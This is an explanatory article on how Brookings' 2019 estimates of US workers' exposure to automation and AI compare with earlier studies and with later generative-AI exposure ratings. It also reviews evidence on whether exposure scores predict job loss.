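# How Robert Maxim's AI and automation exposure estimates held up after generative AI

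## What did the two 2019 studies measure, and how did they differ from earlier estimates?

In research on work and technology, exposure is the degree to which a job's tasks overlap with what a technology can do. The technology may replace an exposed worker, help them, or leave their job unchanged. Economists usually estimate exposure for each occupation, then average those estimates across the workers in a town, industry or demographic group.

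Robert Maxim is a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C. In 2019, he and his colleagues Mark Muro and Jacob Whiton wrote two studies of exposure to automation and AI in the United States. The first, published in January, covered all kinds of automation, grouping robots, ordinary software and AI together. The second, published in November, covered only AI, which in practice meant machine learning, a technique that finds statistical patterns in data and uses them to make predictions. Both came out at least three years before ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images) to a mass public.

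### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Both studies rest on an idea that the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane put forward in 2003. Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019) explain in *Automation and Artificial Intelligence* that a job, in this view, is a bundle of tasks to which a worker applies skills in exchange for wages. Machines take over some of these tasks but rarely all of them. For example, O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what each occupation involves, lists 29 tasks for radiologists, and software that reads scans is relevant to two of them.

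The task approach also explains who lost ground to computers. Computers could do routine tasks, such as filing records or running a fixed assembly operation, because a programmer could write down the steps. In the first part of the January study, which covers 1980 to 2016, the authors found that routine tasks clustered in middle-wage jobs, where employment and pay grew most slowly even as the economy added 54 million jobs. The numbers that people usually quote come from the second part, which looks forward.

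### January: automation in general

For their forward-looking analysis, Muro and his colleagues used occupation ratings that the McKinsey Global Institute had produced for its 2017 report *A Future That Works*. McKinsey's researchers split more than 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 work activities and judged which of these existing technology could perform. Each occupation's automation potential was the share of its current tasks, from 0% to 100%, that demonstrated technology could technically do. Application software developers got 8%, registered nurses 29%, computer programmers 38%, food preparation workers 91% and packaging machine operators 100%.

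The Brookings team combined these national ratings with counts of how many people held each job in each place, which came from the data firm EMSI. The result for a place is an employment-weighted average:

*local average = sum over all occupations of (share of local jobs × automation potential)*

In two invented towns, everyone is either an application developer (8% automatable) or a computer programmer (38% automatable). In the first, 80% of workers are developers and 20% are programmers, so the average is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 38% = 14%. In the second, the shares are reversed, and the average is 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 38% = 32%. The 18-point gap comes entirely from the mix of jobs, because each occupation has the same score in both towns. If employers in one town adopted new software twice as fast, neither average would change. Muro and colleagues acknowledge that their regional differences "depend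 purely" on the local mix of industries and occupations.

Automation exposure varies less among large cities than headlines suggest, because every large city needs cooks, clerks and nurses. Among the 100 largest metropolitan areas, the report's main text gives a range from 50% of tasks in Toledo, Ohio, to 39% in Washington, D.C. Its appendix lists 49.0% and 39.8%, a gap of about nine points instead of eleven. States differ even less, from 48.7% in Indiana to 42.4% in New York. Exposure is higher in small factory towns such as Dalton, Georgia (56.0%) and Kokomo, Indiana (54.7%).

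For the country as a whole the average was 46%, and Muro and colleagues sorted jobs into three bands:

- High exposure, meaning more than 70% of tasks automatable: 25% of employment, or 36 million jobs.
- Medium exposure, from 30% to 70%: 36%, or 52 million jobs.
- Low exposure, under 30%: 39%, or 57 million jobs.

Automation potential differed most by education. It averaged 24% in occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree and 55% in those that do not. The gap was narrower between workers who have a bachelor's degree (29%) and those who do not (49%), presumably because many graduates hold jobs that do not require one. Automation potential was highest in the lowest-paid occupations and fell steadily as wages rose, whereas automation in the computer era had put the most pressure on middle-wage occupations.

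Other group differences arose because the groups tend to hold different jobs. Workers aged 16 to 24 averaged 49%, largely because many of them prepare and serve food, while workers aged 25 to 54 averaged 40%. Men averaged 43% and women 40%. Hispanic workers averaged 47% and Black workers 44%, compared with 40% for white workers and 39% for Asian workers.

The authors qualified their finding on pay, writing that AI might begin to put pressure on better-paid, non-routine work. In an endnote, they cited unfinished research by Michael Webb, then an economics doctoral student at Stanford. Ten months later, they based the second study on his data.

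### November: AI alone

McKinsey's ratings depended on expert judgment, and there was little experience with machine learning to base that judgment on. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, instead uses a six-step procedure to measure how much the wording of AI patents overlaps with that of job descriptions. Companies pay to file patents, so a patent is some evidence that somebody expects a commercial use.

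1. Webb searched Google's patent database for titles and abstracts containing phrases such as "neural network", "deep learning" or "reinforcement learning". This gave 16,485 AI patents, which the Brookings authors round to 16,400.
2. A parsing program pulled out each verb and its object from the patent titles. "Method for diagnosing diseases" becomes the pair (diagnose, disease). There were 8,264 such pairs.
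3. Because patents and job descriptions use words of different generality, Webb grouped the nouns into broader concepts. A patent about mammals can then match a task about animals.
4. Each grouped pair received a frequency: its share of all the pairs in AI patent titles.
5. The same program extracted pairs from the O\*NET task descriptions, and each of these took on the frequency of similar pairs in the patents.
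6. Webb averaged the frequencies across an occupation, giving more weight to tasks that are frequent, important and relevant to the job.

His worked example is the precision agriculture technician, who uses mapping and sensor data to manage fields. One task, analyzing geospatial data to determine its implications for farming, yields the pairs (analyze, datum) at 0.469% and (determine, implication) at 0.837%. Another task, keeping records, yields (maintain, record) at zero, since it hardly ever appears in AI patents. The first task has a weight of 0.048 and the second 0.049. The occupation has 22 tasks, but if these two were the only ones, its score would be 0.048 × (0.469 + 0.837), divided by (0.048 × 2 + 0.049 × 1), or about 0.43%.

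A number like 0.43% means little to most readers, so the Brookings authors used standardized scores. These show how many standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) an occupation is above or below the average occupation, which scores zero. A score of 1 is well above average, but it doesn't tell readers what share of the job AI can do.

Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019), in *What jobs are affected by AI?*, found at least one match with AI patents in 740 of the 769 occupations. Market research analysts and marketing specialists scored 3.03, sales managers 2.77 and computer programmers 1.96. Restaurant cooks scored −1.37, near the bottom. Exposure rose with pay up to around the 90th percentile of wages, then dipped for the best-paid jobs, such as chief executive. Men averaged 0.22 and women −0.06. Exposure was highest in mid-career, whereas the January study had found young workers most at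 risk.

The two studies' ratings for the same occupational groups show how much the picture changed, and where it did not:

| Occupational group | January: share of tasks automatable | November: standardized AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 56% | 1.48 |
| Computer and mathematical | 37% | 1.04 |
| Production | 79% | 0.84 |
| Business and financial operations | 14% | 0.64 |
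| Management | 23% | 0.25 |
| Office and administrative support | 60% | −0.34 |
| Food preparation and serving | 81% | −0.92 |
| All occupations | 46% | 0.00 |

Business and finance moved from the bottom of the list to well above average, and food service went from the top to the bottom. Office support fell below average because, on Webb's evidence, ordinary software patents describe storing and reproducing information, while AI patents describe recognizing, predicting and classifying. The exposure found in the November study was not limited to white-collar workers, since production and farm workers ranked above average, as they had before. Factories use machine learning to spot defects and anticipate breakdowns, and Webb gives sorting farm products as an example of a task with patterns stable enough for a machine to learn.

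The rankings of metropolitan areas also changed unevenly. San Jose, California, was second from the bottom among large metropolitan areas in the January study but first in November, with a score of 0.20. Las Vegas, with its hotels and restaurants, fell from fifth to 98th. But Elkhart, Indiana, and Dalton, both manufacturing centers, were among the three most exposed of all metropolitan areas in both studies. Toledo and Washington, which were at opposite ends of the January range, had nearly equal scores in November, at 0.03 and 0.04.

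### Two November figures that need care

Muro and colleagues put the share of jobs with high exposure to AI at 17.8%, or about 25 million jobs. Another 34.2% had medium exposure and 48.0% low. Webb's scores have no natural 70% mark, so the team found where the 30% and 70% lines fell in the ranking of occupations by McKinsey's ratings, and drew lines at the same places in the ranking by AI score. This gave thresholds of −0.22 and 0.78. Roughly the same proportion of *occupations* therefore counts as highly exposed in both studies by design. The share of jobs fell from 25% in January's study to 18% because fewer people work in the occupations at the top of the AI list than at the top of the automation list, so the drop does not show that AI reaches fewer jobs than automation in general.

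The second is a comparison by education. Brookings' *What jobs are affected by AI?*, the web summary of the study, says that workers with graduate or professional degrees would be "almost four times as exposed" to AI as those with only a high school diploma. The two groups averaged 0.15 and 0.04, a ratio of 3.75. But that ratio is not meaningful, because zero on this scale means average exposure, not no exposure. Workers who did not finish high school averaged 0.00, so the same calculation would make workers with graduate or professional degrees infinitely more exposed than them. Ratios of Celsius temperatures fail for the same reason, since 20 degrees is not four times as hot as 5.

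*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), a comparison of exposure measures, gives the original scale of the patent-based score, which allows a rough estimate of the real gap. The mean is 0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.29. If the Brookings scores convert on the same basis, the 0.15 for graduate degree holders becomes about 0.46 and the 0.04 for high school graduates becomes about 0.43, a difference of about 7%. Holders of bachelor's degrees, whom the summary calls "more than five times as exposed" as high school graduates, would be about 11% more exposed. More educated workers would still be more exposed, but by much less than the summary's wording suggests. The summary does explain that the scores are relative and are not percentages of tasks.

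There are also doubts about the patent measure itself. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) credits it with matching technology directly to tasks, but warns that a verb and noun alone can lose the context that gives them meaning. For example, computer programmers score 1.96 and web developers −0.07, a gap that seems too wide for two such similar jobs and may reflect how O\*NET words their tasks more than differences in the work. *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* (2021) compares Webb's AI scores with another patent-based measure, built from a broader set of digital technologies, and reports no correlation between them. This is partly because the two measures cover different patents and match them to tasks differently, so the result does not show that Webb's scores are wrong, but it does mean that patent-based estimates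 of exposure depend on which patents are used and how they are matched to tasks.

Webb checked the scores for lawyers against a detailed study of legal work by Dana Remus and Frank Levy. The scores and the study agreed on 95.4% of the work, weighted by the time lawyers spend on each task, which is good evidence for the scores in that one occupation. Webb also warned against reading any score as a forecast of job losses, as did the Brookings authors.

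### Why earlier estimates ran from 9% to 47%

The best-known earlier estimate came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who estimated in 2013 that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerization. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the OECD, put the figure at 9%, both for the United States and on average across 21 countries. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, also writing for the OECD, estimated 14% across 32 countries in 2018, and about 10% for the United States. The 25% figure in the January Brookings study falls between Frey and Osborne's estimate and the OECD ones.

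All four estimates use 70% as the threshold for high risk, which makes them look more comparable than they are. Frey and Osborne asked machine learning specialists to help label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels, using O\*NET measures of dexterity, creativity and social skill, and applied it to 702 occupations. Their 70% is the probability that a whole occupation is automatable, while the January study's 70% is the share of an occupation's tasks that are automatable. The same occupation could score 80% on the first measure and 50% on the second.

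The unit of analysis matters even more, and accounts for most of the difference between Frey and Osborne's 47% and the OECD study's 9%. Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same risk. In the OECD study, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn instead estimated each person's risk from a survey in which adults described what they do at work. This captures differences within an occupation, such as between a bookkeeper who spends the day entering figures and one who advises clients. In a 2017 follow-up paper, they isolated the effect using US data. When they accounted for differences within occupations and held the rest of the method fixed, the share at high risk fell from 38% to 9%.

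| Estimate | What the authors rated | Main data | Meaning of the 70% line | US jobs above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Occupations | O\*NET and expert labels | Probability of automation | 47% |
| Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016 | Individual workers' jobs | OECD survey of adults | Probability of automation | 9% |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018 | Individual workers' jobs | OECD survey of adults | Probability of automation | About 10% |
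| Muro and colleagues, January 2019 | Occupations | McKinsey task ratings | Share of tasks automatable | 25% |

The two OECD papers have similar estimates for the United States, so much of the gap between their overall figures of 9% and 14% comes from which countries each covered.

Muro and colleagues set the cut-off for high exposure at 70% of an occupation's tasks, a choice they call "mostly arbitrary". They chose it because other researchers used it and because the ratings show a natural break just above it, though some of their own tests suggested that a cut-off between 75% and 85% would be more realistic. Raising the cut-off from 70% to 90% reduces the share of US employment that counts as highly exposed from a quarter to 4%, or 7 million jobs. Only half a percent of workers, some 740,000 people, were in occupations where machines could do every task.

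## Which workers and places look most exposed to generative AI?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of 2022. It runs on a large language model, which learns statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to produce new text or computer code. Neither 2019 study covered anything like it, so economists had to rate jobs' exposure again. Three of Brookings' later studies use the same set of ratings, which came largely from OpenAI's own researchers. Mark Muro co-wrote Brookings' main exposure studies from 2024 to 2026, but Robert Maxim is not listed as an author.

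### How OpenAI's researchers rated tasks

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took the 19,265 tasks in the O\*NET database and asked the same question about each. Could a language model at least halve the time a person needs for this task, with no loss of quality? The answer put each task under one of three labels:

- **No exposure:** the model would save little time or make the result worse.
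- **Direct exposure:** a person using ChatGPT alone could do the task in half the time or less.
- **Exposure with added software:** ChatGPT alone would not be enough, but a tool built on top of the model could halve the time. A legal research service that checks the model's answers against real cases is one such tool.

An occupation's main score counts directly exposed tasks in full and tasks that need added software as half, because someone still has to invest in the software. Suppose a job has ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are directly exposed, four need added software and four have no exposure. Its main score is (2 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10, or 40%. The score would be 20% if the tasks needing software counted as zero, and 60% if they counted in full.

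The national figures depend just as heavily on this choice. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers have more than half their tasks exposed to a language model alone. The figure is about 19% on the main score and up to 49% assuming all the added software exists. As in the 2019 studies, exposure can mean that AI replaces workers or that it helps them.

People and an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, did the rating. The human raters were the authors, plus contractors who had reviewed OpenAI's models, so they knew the technology better than most of the jobs. GPT-4 chose the same label as the human raters about two-thirds of the time, though the ratings agreed more closely when averaged by occupation. The score takes little account of how important each task is to a job. Barbers came out as fairly exposed, which the authors list among their "curious results".

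### Clerical work moved up, factory and farm work moved down

In *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work*, Kinder, de Souza Briggs and colleagues (2024) applied these ratings to the US workforce and found that more than 30% of workers could see at least half of their tasks affected, and 85% at least a tenth. Eloundou and colleagues had estimated 19% and 80%. Some of the gap may come from Brookings' use of GPT-4's ratings, which were slightly higher than the human ones. On average, GPT-4 rated 34% of an occupation's tasks as exposed, compared with 30% for the human raters.

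Exposure was highest in computing, business and finance, engineering, law, and office and administrative support. Nurses and elementary school teachers were in the middle, and generative AI could save them a lot of time on about a third of their tasks. Manual blue-collar work was the least exposed.

The November 2019 study anticipated much of the upper end of this list. Computing, engineering and business occupations scored well above average on Webb's patent measure, and exposure rose with pay before dipping near the top of the pay scale, as it does in the newer ratings. But the study placed office support below average and farming and production well above it, the reverse of their positions in the newer ratings. The January 2019 study was closer on clerical work, because it rated office support above average.

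The change in clerical work also reversed the exposure gap between men and women. Men had the higher average exposure score in November 2019, partly because more of them work in factories and engineering. Kinder and colleagues found that 36% of women, against 25% of men, work in occupations where generative AI could halve the time needed for at least half of the tasks. Nearly 19 million Americans work in office and administrative support, the overwhelming majority of them women. When Kinder and colleagues looked for tasks that GPT-4 could complete without human oversight, office support again stood out.

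Patents and language-model ratings give different results partly because they describe different technologies. The AI patents Webb studied cover the control of physical things such as engines, robots and turbines. Muro and colleagues described one use, spotting faulty garments on a production line, that a chatbot cannot perform. A clerk's letters, forms and records barely appear in the patents, but language models handle such material well.

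A patent match also doesn't show how much time a tool would save. The OpenAI raters had to judge that, and their test was demanding.

Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with Webb's, holding pay and several older measures constant. By the human ratings, occupations at the top of Webb's AI ranking were only about 7 percentage points more exposed than those at the bottom. Occupations at the top of his separate robot ranking were about 37 points less exposed than those at the bottom. Webb's AI ranking overlaps with the older measures, so the 7-point figure may understate how well it, on its own, matches the human ratings. The robot result is easier to interpret, since a language model can do less in jobs that involve more physical work.

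Task ratings of either kind can miss a threat to a whole occupation. Kinder and colleagues give the example of fashion models, whose listed tasks include applying makeup and posing. The job looks safe because a language model cannot do those tasks, but a retailer could replace fashion models with AI-generated images.

### The most exposed places are now large office economies

In February 2025, Muro, Shriya Methkupally and Molly Kinder used the occupation ratings to estimate exposure by place. Their Brookings report, *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts*, estimated that 43% of workers in San Jose could see half or more of their tasks change, compared with 31% in Las Vegas. The average share was 35% in metropolitan areas and 30% elsewhere.

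The three Brookings studies use different scales, so only ranks or directions are comparable. The 2019 ranks below are among the 100 largest metropolitan areas, where 1st is the most exposed.

| Metropolitan area | January 2019: automation | November 2019: AI | February 2025: generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose | 99th | 1st | High |
| Washington | 100th | 18th | High |
| Toledo | 1st | 32nd | Low |
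| Las Vegas | 5th | 98th | Low |
| Greensboro–High Point, N.C. | Near the top | 9th | |

The order has reversed since January 2019. Compared with November 2019, San Jose is still high and Las Vegas still low, but Washington and Toledo, which had almost equal scores then, are now far apart. This is probably because Toledo's factories raised its score under the patent measure but do not under the new one. Fort Wayne, Indiana, another manufacturing center, ranked 44th among all metropolitan areas in November 2019, but the 2025 authors name it as one of the less exposed.

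The authors call the new geography "exactly opposite" to that of earlier automation. That fairly describes the ranking, but the gap between metropolitan and other areas is only five percentage points. Differences within a state can be much larger. In California, exposure ranges from 42.8% in Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, to 26.7% in rural Mono County.

What the percentages mean is also unclear. The text describes them as shares of workers who could see half or more of their tasks change. But according to the method note, the authors multiplied each occupation's average rating by local employment and added up the results. Taken literally, that gives the average exposure of local jobs, not the share of workers above a 50% line. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing places than for counting affected workers.

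A separate ranking from August 2026, *The U.S. metros where AI could reshape work the most, ranked* (Sellers, 2026), supports the broad pattern. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, scored 386 metropolitan areas using its own ratings of almost 2,900 workplace skills and the mix of jobs that local employers had advertised over a year. A higher score means that generative AI could do more of the skills in a typical local posting, either alone or with people checking its work. San Jose came first with 59, followed by Seattle (57), Washington (54), San Francisco (53) and Austin (52). The average was 44 and the lowest scores were about 40, so most places differ little.

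The Indeed list is a useful check on the November 2019 ranking. Six of Indeed's ten most exposed areas were among the top 60 of all metropolitan areas in November, including the less obvious Huntsville, Alabama, which has an aerospace industry, and Lexington Park, Maryland, home to a naval air station. The patent measure ranked the other four much lower, with San Diego 130th, Austin 168th, Los Angeles 175th and New York 190th. It also placed farming centers such as Bakersfield, California, near the top, but none of those are in Indeed's top ten. Indeed's scores describe advertised jobs, though, which may differ from the jobs people already hold.

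The counties most exposed to AI also tend to vote Democratic. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) uses Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, giving twice as much weight to uses in which Claude completes a task with little input as to those in which a person works alongside it. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election. Muro, Jones and Methkupally attribute this to where office and technology workers live, and do not claim that exposure changes votes. Georgia and Arizona are exceptions, as Donald Trump won both and they are among the 15 most exposed states. Nevada ranks last. It was also near the bottom in November 2019, after ranking among the most exposed states in January of that year.

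### Did generative AI "upend" the 2019 assumptions?

Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, contrasted the new Brookings map with "the 2019 paper" in AEI's *AI and American Dynamism* (2025). He wrote that generative AI had upended the paper's assumptions. He was referring to the January 2019 study and did not discuss the November one.

Orrell is right about the January study's ranking of places. In that study, Muro and colleagues described San Jose, Washington, New York and Boston as relatively protected by their professional and business jobs, which are now exposed to language models. Orrell is less accurate about their method. He wrote that they used early computer and automation trends to estimate AI's impact through 2030, but their forward-looking figures came from McKinsey's task ratings, not the 1980–2016 data. Muro and colleagues had also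 warned that AI might begin to put pressure on better-paid work.

The November study is the larger problem for Orrell's argument, because in it the same three authors had moved professionals and San Jose to the top of the list three years before ChatGPT. Orrell also presents the switch from "risk" to "exposure" as a new perspective in 2025, but Muro and colleagues had already defined exposure in November 2019 as an impact that could be positive or negative. Generative AI did overturn parts of the November ranking, mainly its low scores for clerical work and its high scores for farms and factories. It is easy to come to Orrell's reading from the February 2025 paper, because its authors compare generative AI with earlier automation and not with the machine learning of the November study.

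### Which exposed workers could cope with losing a job?

A software developer and a receptionist may both be highly exposed, but the developer probably has more savings and more places to apply. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (January 2026) was written to measure that difference. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote it with Muro and Methkupally. Manning had also worked on the OpenAI ratings.

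Their index of adaptive capacity combines four features of the people in an occupation:

- their savings and other money they could quickly spend;
- their age, since older workers find it harder to get new jobs;
- how well their skills transfer to other occupations, with more weight on occupations that are growing;
- how densely populated the places where they work are, since dense labor markets offer more alternatives.

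The researchers then compared the index with the OpenAI exposure ratings across 356 occupations, which cover about 96% of the workforce. They counted the top quarter of occupations by exposure as highly exposed, whereas the January 2019 study used a 70% line. The highly exposed occupations employ 37.1 million people, of whom 26.5 million are in jobs with above-median adaptive capacity, such as software developer, lawyer and financial manager.

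Another 6.1 million highly exposed workers, about 4% of all workers studied, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. Women make up 86% of this group. Its largest occupations include general office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million) and receptionists (965,000). Highly exposed workers usually have a good capacity to adapt, and clerical workers are the main exception.

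The places with the highest shares of these workers are college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Carson City, Nevada, rather than technology hubs. Universities and governments in these places employ many administrators. This pattern was hard to see in the patent measure, on which Carson City ranked 312th among all metropolitan areas in November 2019. The share ranges only from 2.4% to 6.9% of workers across metropolitan areas. In Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds*, Muro said that big metropolitan areas still have the largest numbers of vulnerable workers.

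The index describes occupations, so it cannot distinguish a young clerk with savings from an older one without them. More seriously, its evidence comes mostly from local layoffs, after which people could look for similar work elsewhere. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index may be a poor guide if AI affects many related occupations at once. A payroll clerk whose skills transfer mainly to other clerical jobs would then have few jobs to move into.

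Clerical and customer service jobs are also a common route to better pay for people without a degree. In *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026) worked with Opportunity@Work, which focuses on these workers, to study the more than 70 million US workers who have skills but no four-year degree. About 15.6 million of them are in highly exposed jobs, again meaning the top quarter of occupations. Nearly 11 million of those are in "Gateway" occupations, which people tend to enter from low-paid work and leave for better-paid work. For example, a cashier might become a customer service representative, and then a sales representative or human resources assistant.

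If AI reduced the number of customer service jobs, cashiers could lose a route to better-paid work even if their own jobs were safe. Heck and colleagues found that almost half of the routes from Gateway jobs to better-paid ones are highly exposed. Florida has some of the highest local shares of workers without degrees in highly exposed Gateway jobs. The share is 35.5% in Palm Bay, compared with 24.0% in Milwaukee.

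### Several of the ratings predate AI agents

The Brookings studies of October 2024, February 2025 and January 2026 all use the OpenAI ratings from 2023. Eloundou and colleagues had seen what GPT-4 could do, but their instructions to raters described the older GPT-3.5 models then available through ChatGPT. The ratings don't account for today's AI agents, which can carry out long series of steps with little supervision. Even the January 2026 study therefore combines recent data on workers with an assessment of AI that was almost three years old.

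The ratings probably understate current exposure. The main score gave half weight to tasks that needed added software, and companies have since built much of that software. Based on the human ratings, counting those tasks in full would raise average exposure from 30% to 46% of an occupation's tasks. The increase would come mostly in office and professional work, because the raters saw little use for language models in manual jobs even with added software.

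The two later Brookings studies, from April and June 2026, use Anthropic's data instead, and Indeed's skill ratings date from 2025. These newer sources still put technology and office centers such as San Jose, Seattle and San Francisco near the top, so the age of the ratings seems to affect the ranking of places less than it affects the level of exposure. But Anthropic's data come from people who use Claude, so they may understate the exposure of occupations that have been slow to adopt it.

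## Do exposure scores predict job loss?

Muro, Maxim and Whiton did not present their 2019 scores as forecasts of job loss. In January, they described their automation figures as an upper bound, "perhaps even an extreme one", because companies often adopt only part of what a technology makes possible. They suggested reading the figures as a measure of how much work might change, not as a prediction of employment or wages. In November, they wrote that the AI scores did not show whether employers would adopt AI in a given occupation, or whether the effects would be good or bad.

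Their wording was sometimes less careful. The January summary calls the most exposed jobs "high risk". In November, the sentence containing the main disclaimer also mentions that Webb's work suggests "likely job losses". That was an argument by analogy that AI might hurt analysts and managers because earlier robots and software had hurt the occupations exposed to them.

The January figures were the shares of a job's tasks that machines could do, so a figure of 55% does not mean that the job has a 55% chance of disappearing. Some readers still took the scores as forecasts. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. said the November scores measured an occupation's exposure to "the risk of being replaced by AI". It also reported that, according to the January study, workers without a college degree were more than twice as likely as graduates to be replaced by automation.

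### Why exposed jobs may not disappear

One reason is slow adoption. Muro and colleagues cited a McKinsey estimate that the United States had reached only 18% of its "digital potential". In McKinsey's scenarios, adoption would pick up by 2045 and finish no earlier than 2065. That timeline now looks slow for office work, where many people already use language models.

Exposure does seem to indicate where companies will adopt AI, though. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) studied online job advertisements from 2010 to 2018 and found that workplaces with more exposed jobs went on to advertise for more AI specialists. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure went with about 15% more AI vacancies on one measure, and Webb's scores also showed a strong link. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the scores as a guide to when jobs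 will change than to where.

Cheaper output can also raise demand for workers. In the 19th century, mechanized looms cut the labor needed for each yard of cloth, but people bought so much more cloth that the number of textile jobs rose. Acemoglu and colleagues give a formula for when this happens, assuming that AI fully replaces workers in the tasks it takes over and starts as a small share of costs:

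*change in non-AI jobs = exposure × (−1 + (price response × pass-through − 1) × cost saving)*

Exposure here is the share of a workplace's tasks that AI can newly do. The price response is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and pass-through is the share of the cost saving that reaches customers. Suppose AI can do 10% of the tasks at 30% lower cost, customers get the full saving, and the price response is 3. The change in jobs is 0.10 × (−1 + (3 × 1 − 1) × 0.3), a fall of 4%. With a price response of 1, the fall would be 10%, and above about 4.3, the number of jobs would rise. One workplace can therefore gain jobs while another with the same exposure loses them, depending on the price response, which no exposure score includes.

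Jobs also change as machines take over parts of them. Muro and colleagues noted that occupations with new job titles accounted for half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2007, and that their method could not show where such jobs would appear. Workers may also shift to the tasks that machines leave them. Schmidt, Seegmiller and co-authors (2025) studied AI exposure at US firms from 2010 to 2023 and found that demand for workers fell as the average exposure of their tasks rose. Among workers with the same average exposure, however, demand was higher when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could put more effort into the others. The Brookings scores are averages, so a job in which AI does four tasks out of ten gets the same score as one in which it does 40% of every task.

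The last objection is that rival scores differ on which jobs are exposed. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) compared scores from a decade of studies and found that, on average, one score explained only 11% of the variation in another. Even the most similar pair of individual measures, Webb's AI and software scores, explained only 49% of each other's variation. Some of the difference is reasonable, since robots, office software and language models affect different jobs. But a conclusion based on a single score depends on which technology its makers chose to measure.

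One response is to combine scores, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now does. It sorts occupations into four exposure categories using five outside measures, three theoretical and two based on how people use AI, but still describes the future employment effects as uncertain. Combining scores makes the ranking less dependent on one method, but it doesn't solve the problems of adoption and demand.

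### Jobs rated at risk before generative AI

Michael Handel tested the older warnings in a 2022 article for BLS, *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*. He collected 27 occupations that four widely cited works had used as examples of jobs threatened by robots and AI. These occupations made up about a fifth of US employment. He compared their actual growth from 2008 to 2018 with what BLS had projected at the start of the period.

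| Occupation | Projected growth, 2008–18 | Actual growth, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 22.2% | 49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | 17.7% | 32.0% |
| Personal financial advisors | 30.1% | 30.4% |
| Fast food and counter workers | 13.7% | 29.7% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 12.9% | 8.9% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| All 27 occupations | 7.8% | 7.5% |
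| All US occupations | 10.1% | 6.6% |

As a group, the supposedly threatened occupations grew slightly faster than employment as a whole. The steepest declines often had other causes. BLS researchers attributed most of the fall in telemarketing to "do not call" registries and caller ID. Programming jobs had already fallen by 30% between 1999 and 2009. As they kept falling, the number of people developing software applications rose by 83%, so some of the work had probably moved to a different job title.

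The table also shows why job growth or loss in one occupation proves little about the November scores. Financial advisors and programmers are both highly exposed on Webb's measure, yet the number of financial advisors grew by almost a third while the number of programmers fell by two-fifths.

Handel tested other writers' examples, not the Brookings scores, and his data on actual job growth end before either Brookings study came out. He also treats Frey and Osborne's 47% as a forecast of job losses, although they said they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear. His evidence is stronger against predictions of sudden mass job loss than against using exposure scores to rank occupations.

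The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) describes a more direct test of a ranking. Georgieff and Milanez took the automation risks that Nedelkoska and Quintini had estimated from a 2012 survey and compared them with employment changes from 2012 to 2019 in 38 occupational groups across 21 countries. Employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the other half. Workers' time with the same employer also fell more in riskier occupations, by about one extra month over seven years for every 10 points of added risk.

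By this test, the scores predicted which occupations would grow more slowly, but not job loss in general, because employment grew even in the riskier half. There were also large exceptions, such as food preparation assistants, who had the highest estimated risk but whose employment grew faster than that of any other group except information technology professionals.

Factors other than automation could also explain part of the gap between 6% and 18%. In 2012, 74% of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13% of highly educated workers. Higher demand for graduates, for example from increased health care spending, would therefore have widened the gap, as would moving factory work abroad.

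### Hiring and unemployment in exposed jobs

Acemoglu and colleagues' study of job advertisements is the closest test of the data behind the November report because it used Webb's scores. It also used a measure by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, based on which human abilities AI had made progress in, and one by Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock, based on how suitable tasks are for machine learning.

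The researchers gave each workplace an exposure score based on the jobs it advertised in 2010–12. They then measured how its job advertising, excluding ads for AI specialists, had changed by 2016–18. The table shows the approximate change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure.

| Exposure measure | No controls | Workplaces of the same firm | Same firm, also allowing for sales and office jobs |
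|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | −13.8% | −4.8% | −4.0% |
| Webb | −17.2% | −2.2% | +1.5% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | +7.0% | +1.0% | −3.0% |

Comparing workplaces within the same firm matters because firms differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. On the Felten measure, exposed workplaces cut hiring in every comparison. On Webb's measure, their hiring falls a lot in one comparison, falls slightly in the next, and rises in the last by too little to distinguish from zero. The third measure shows no consistent pattern.

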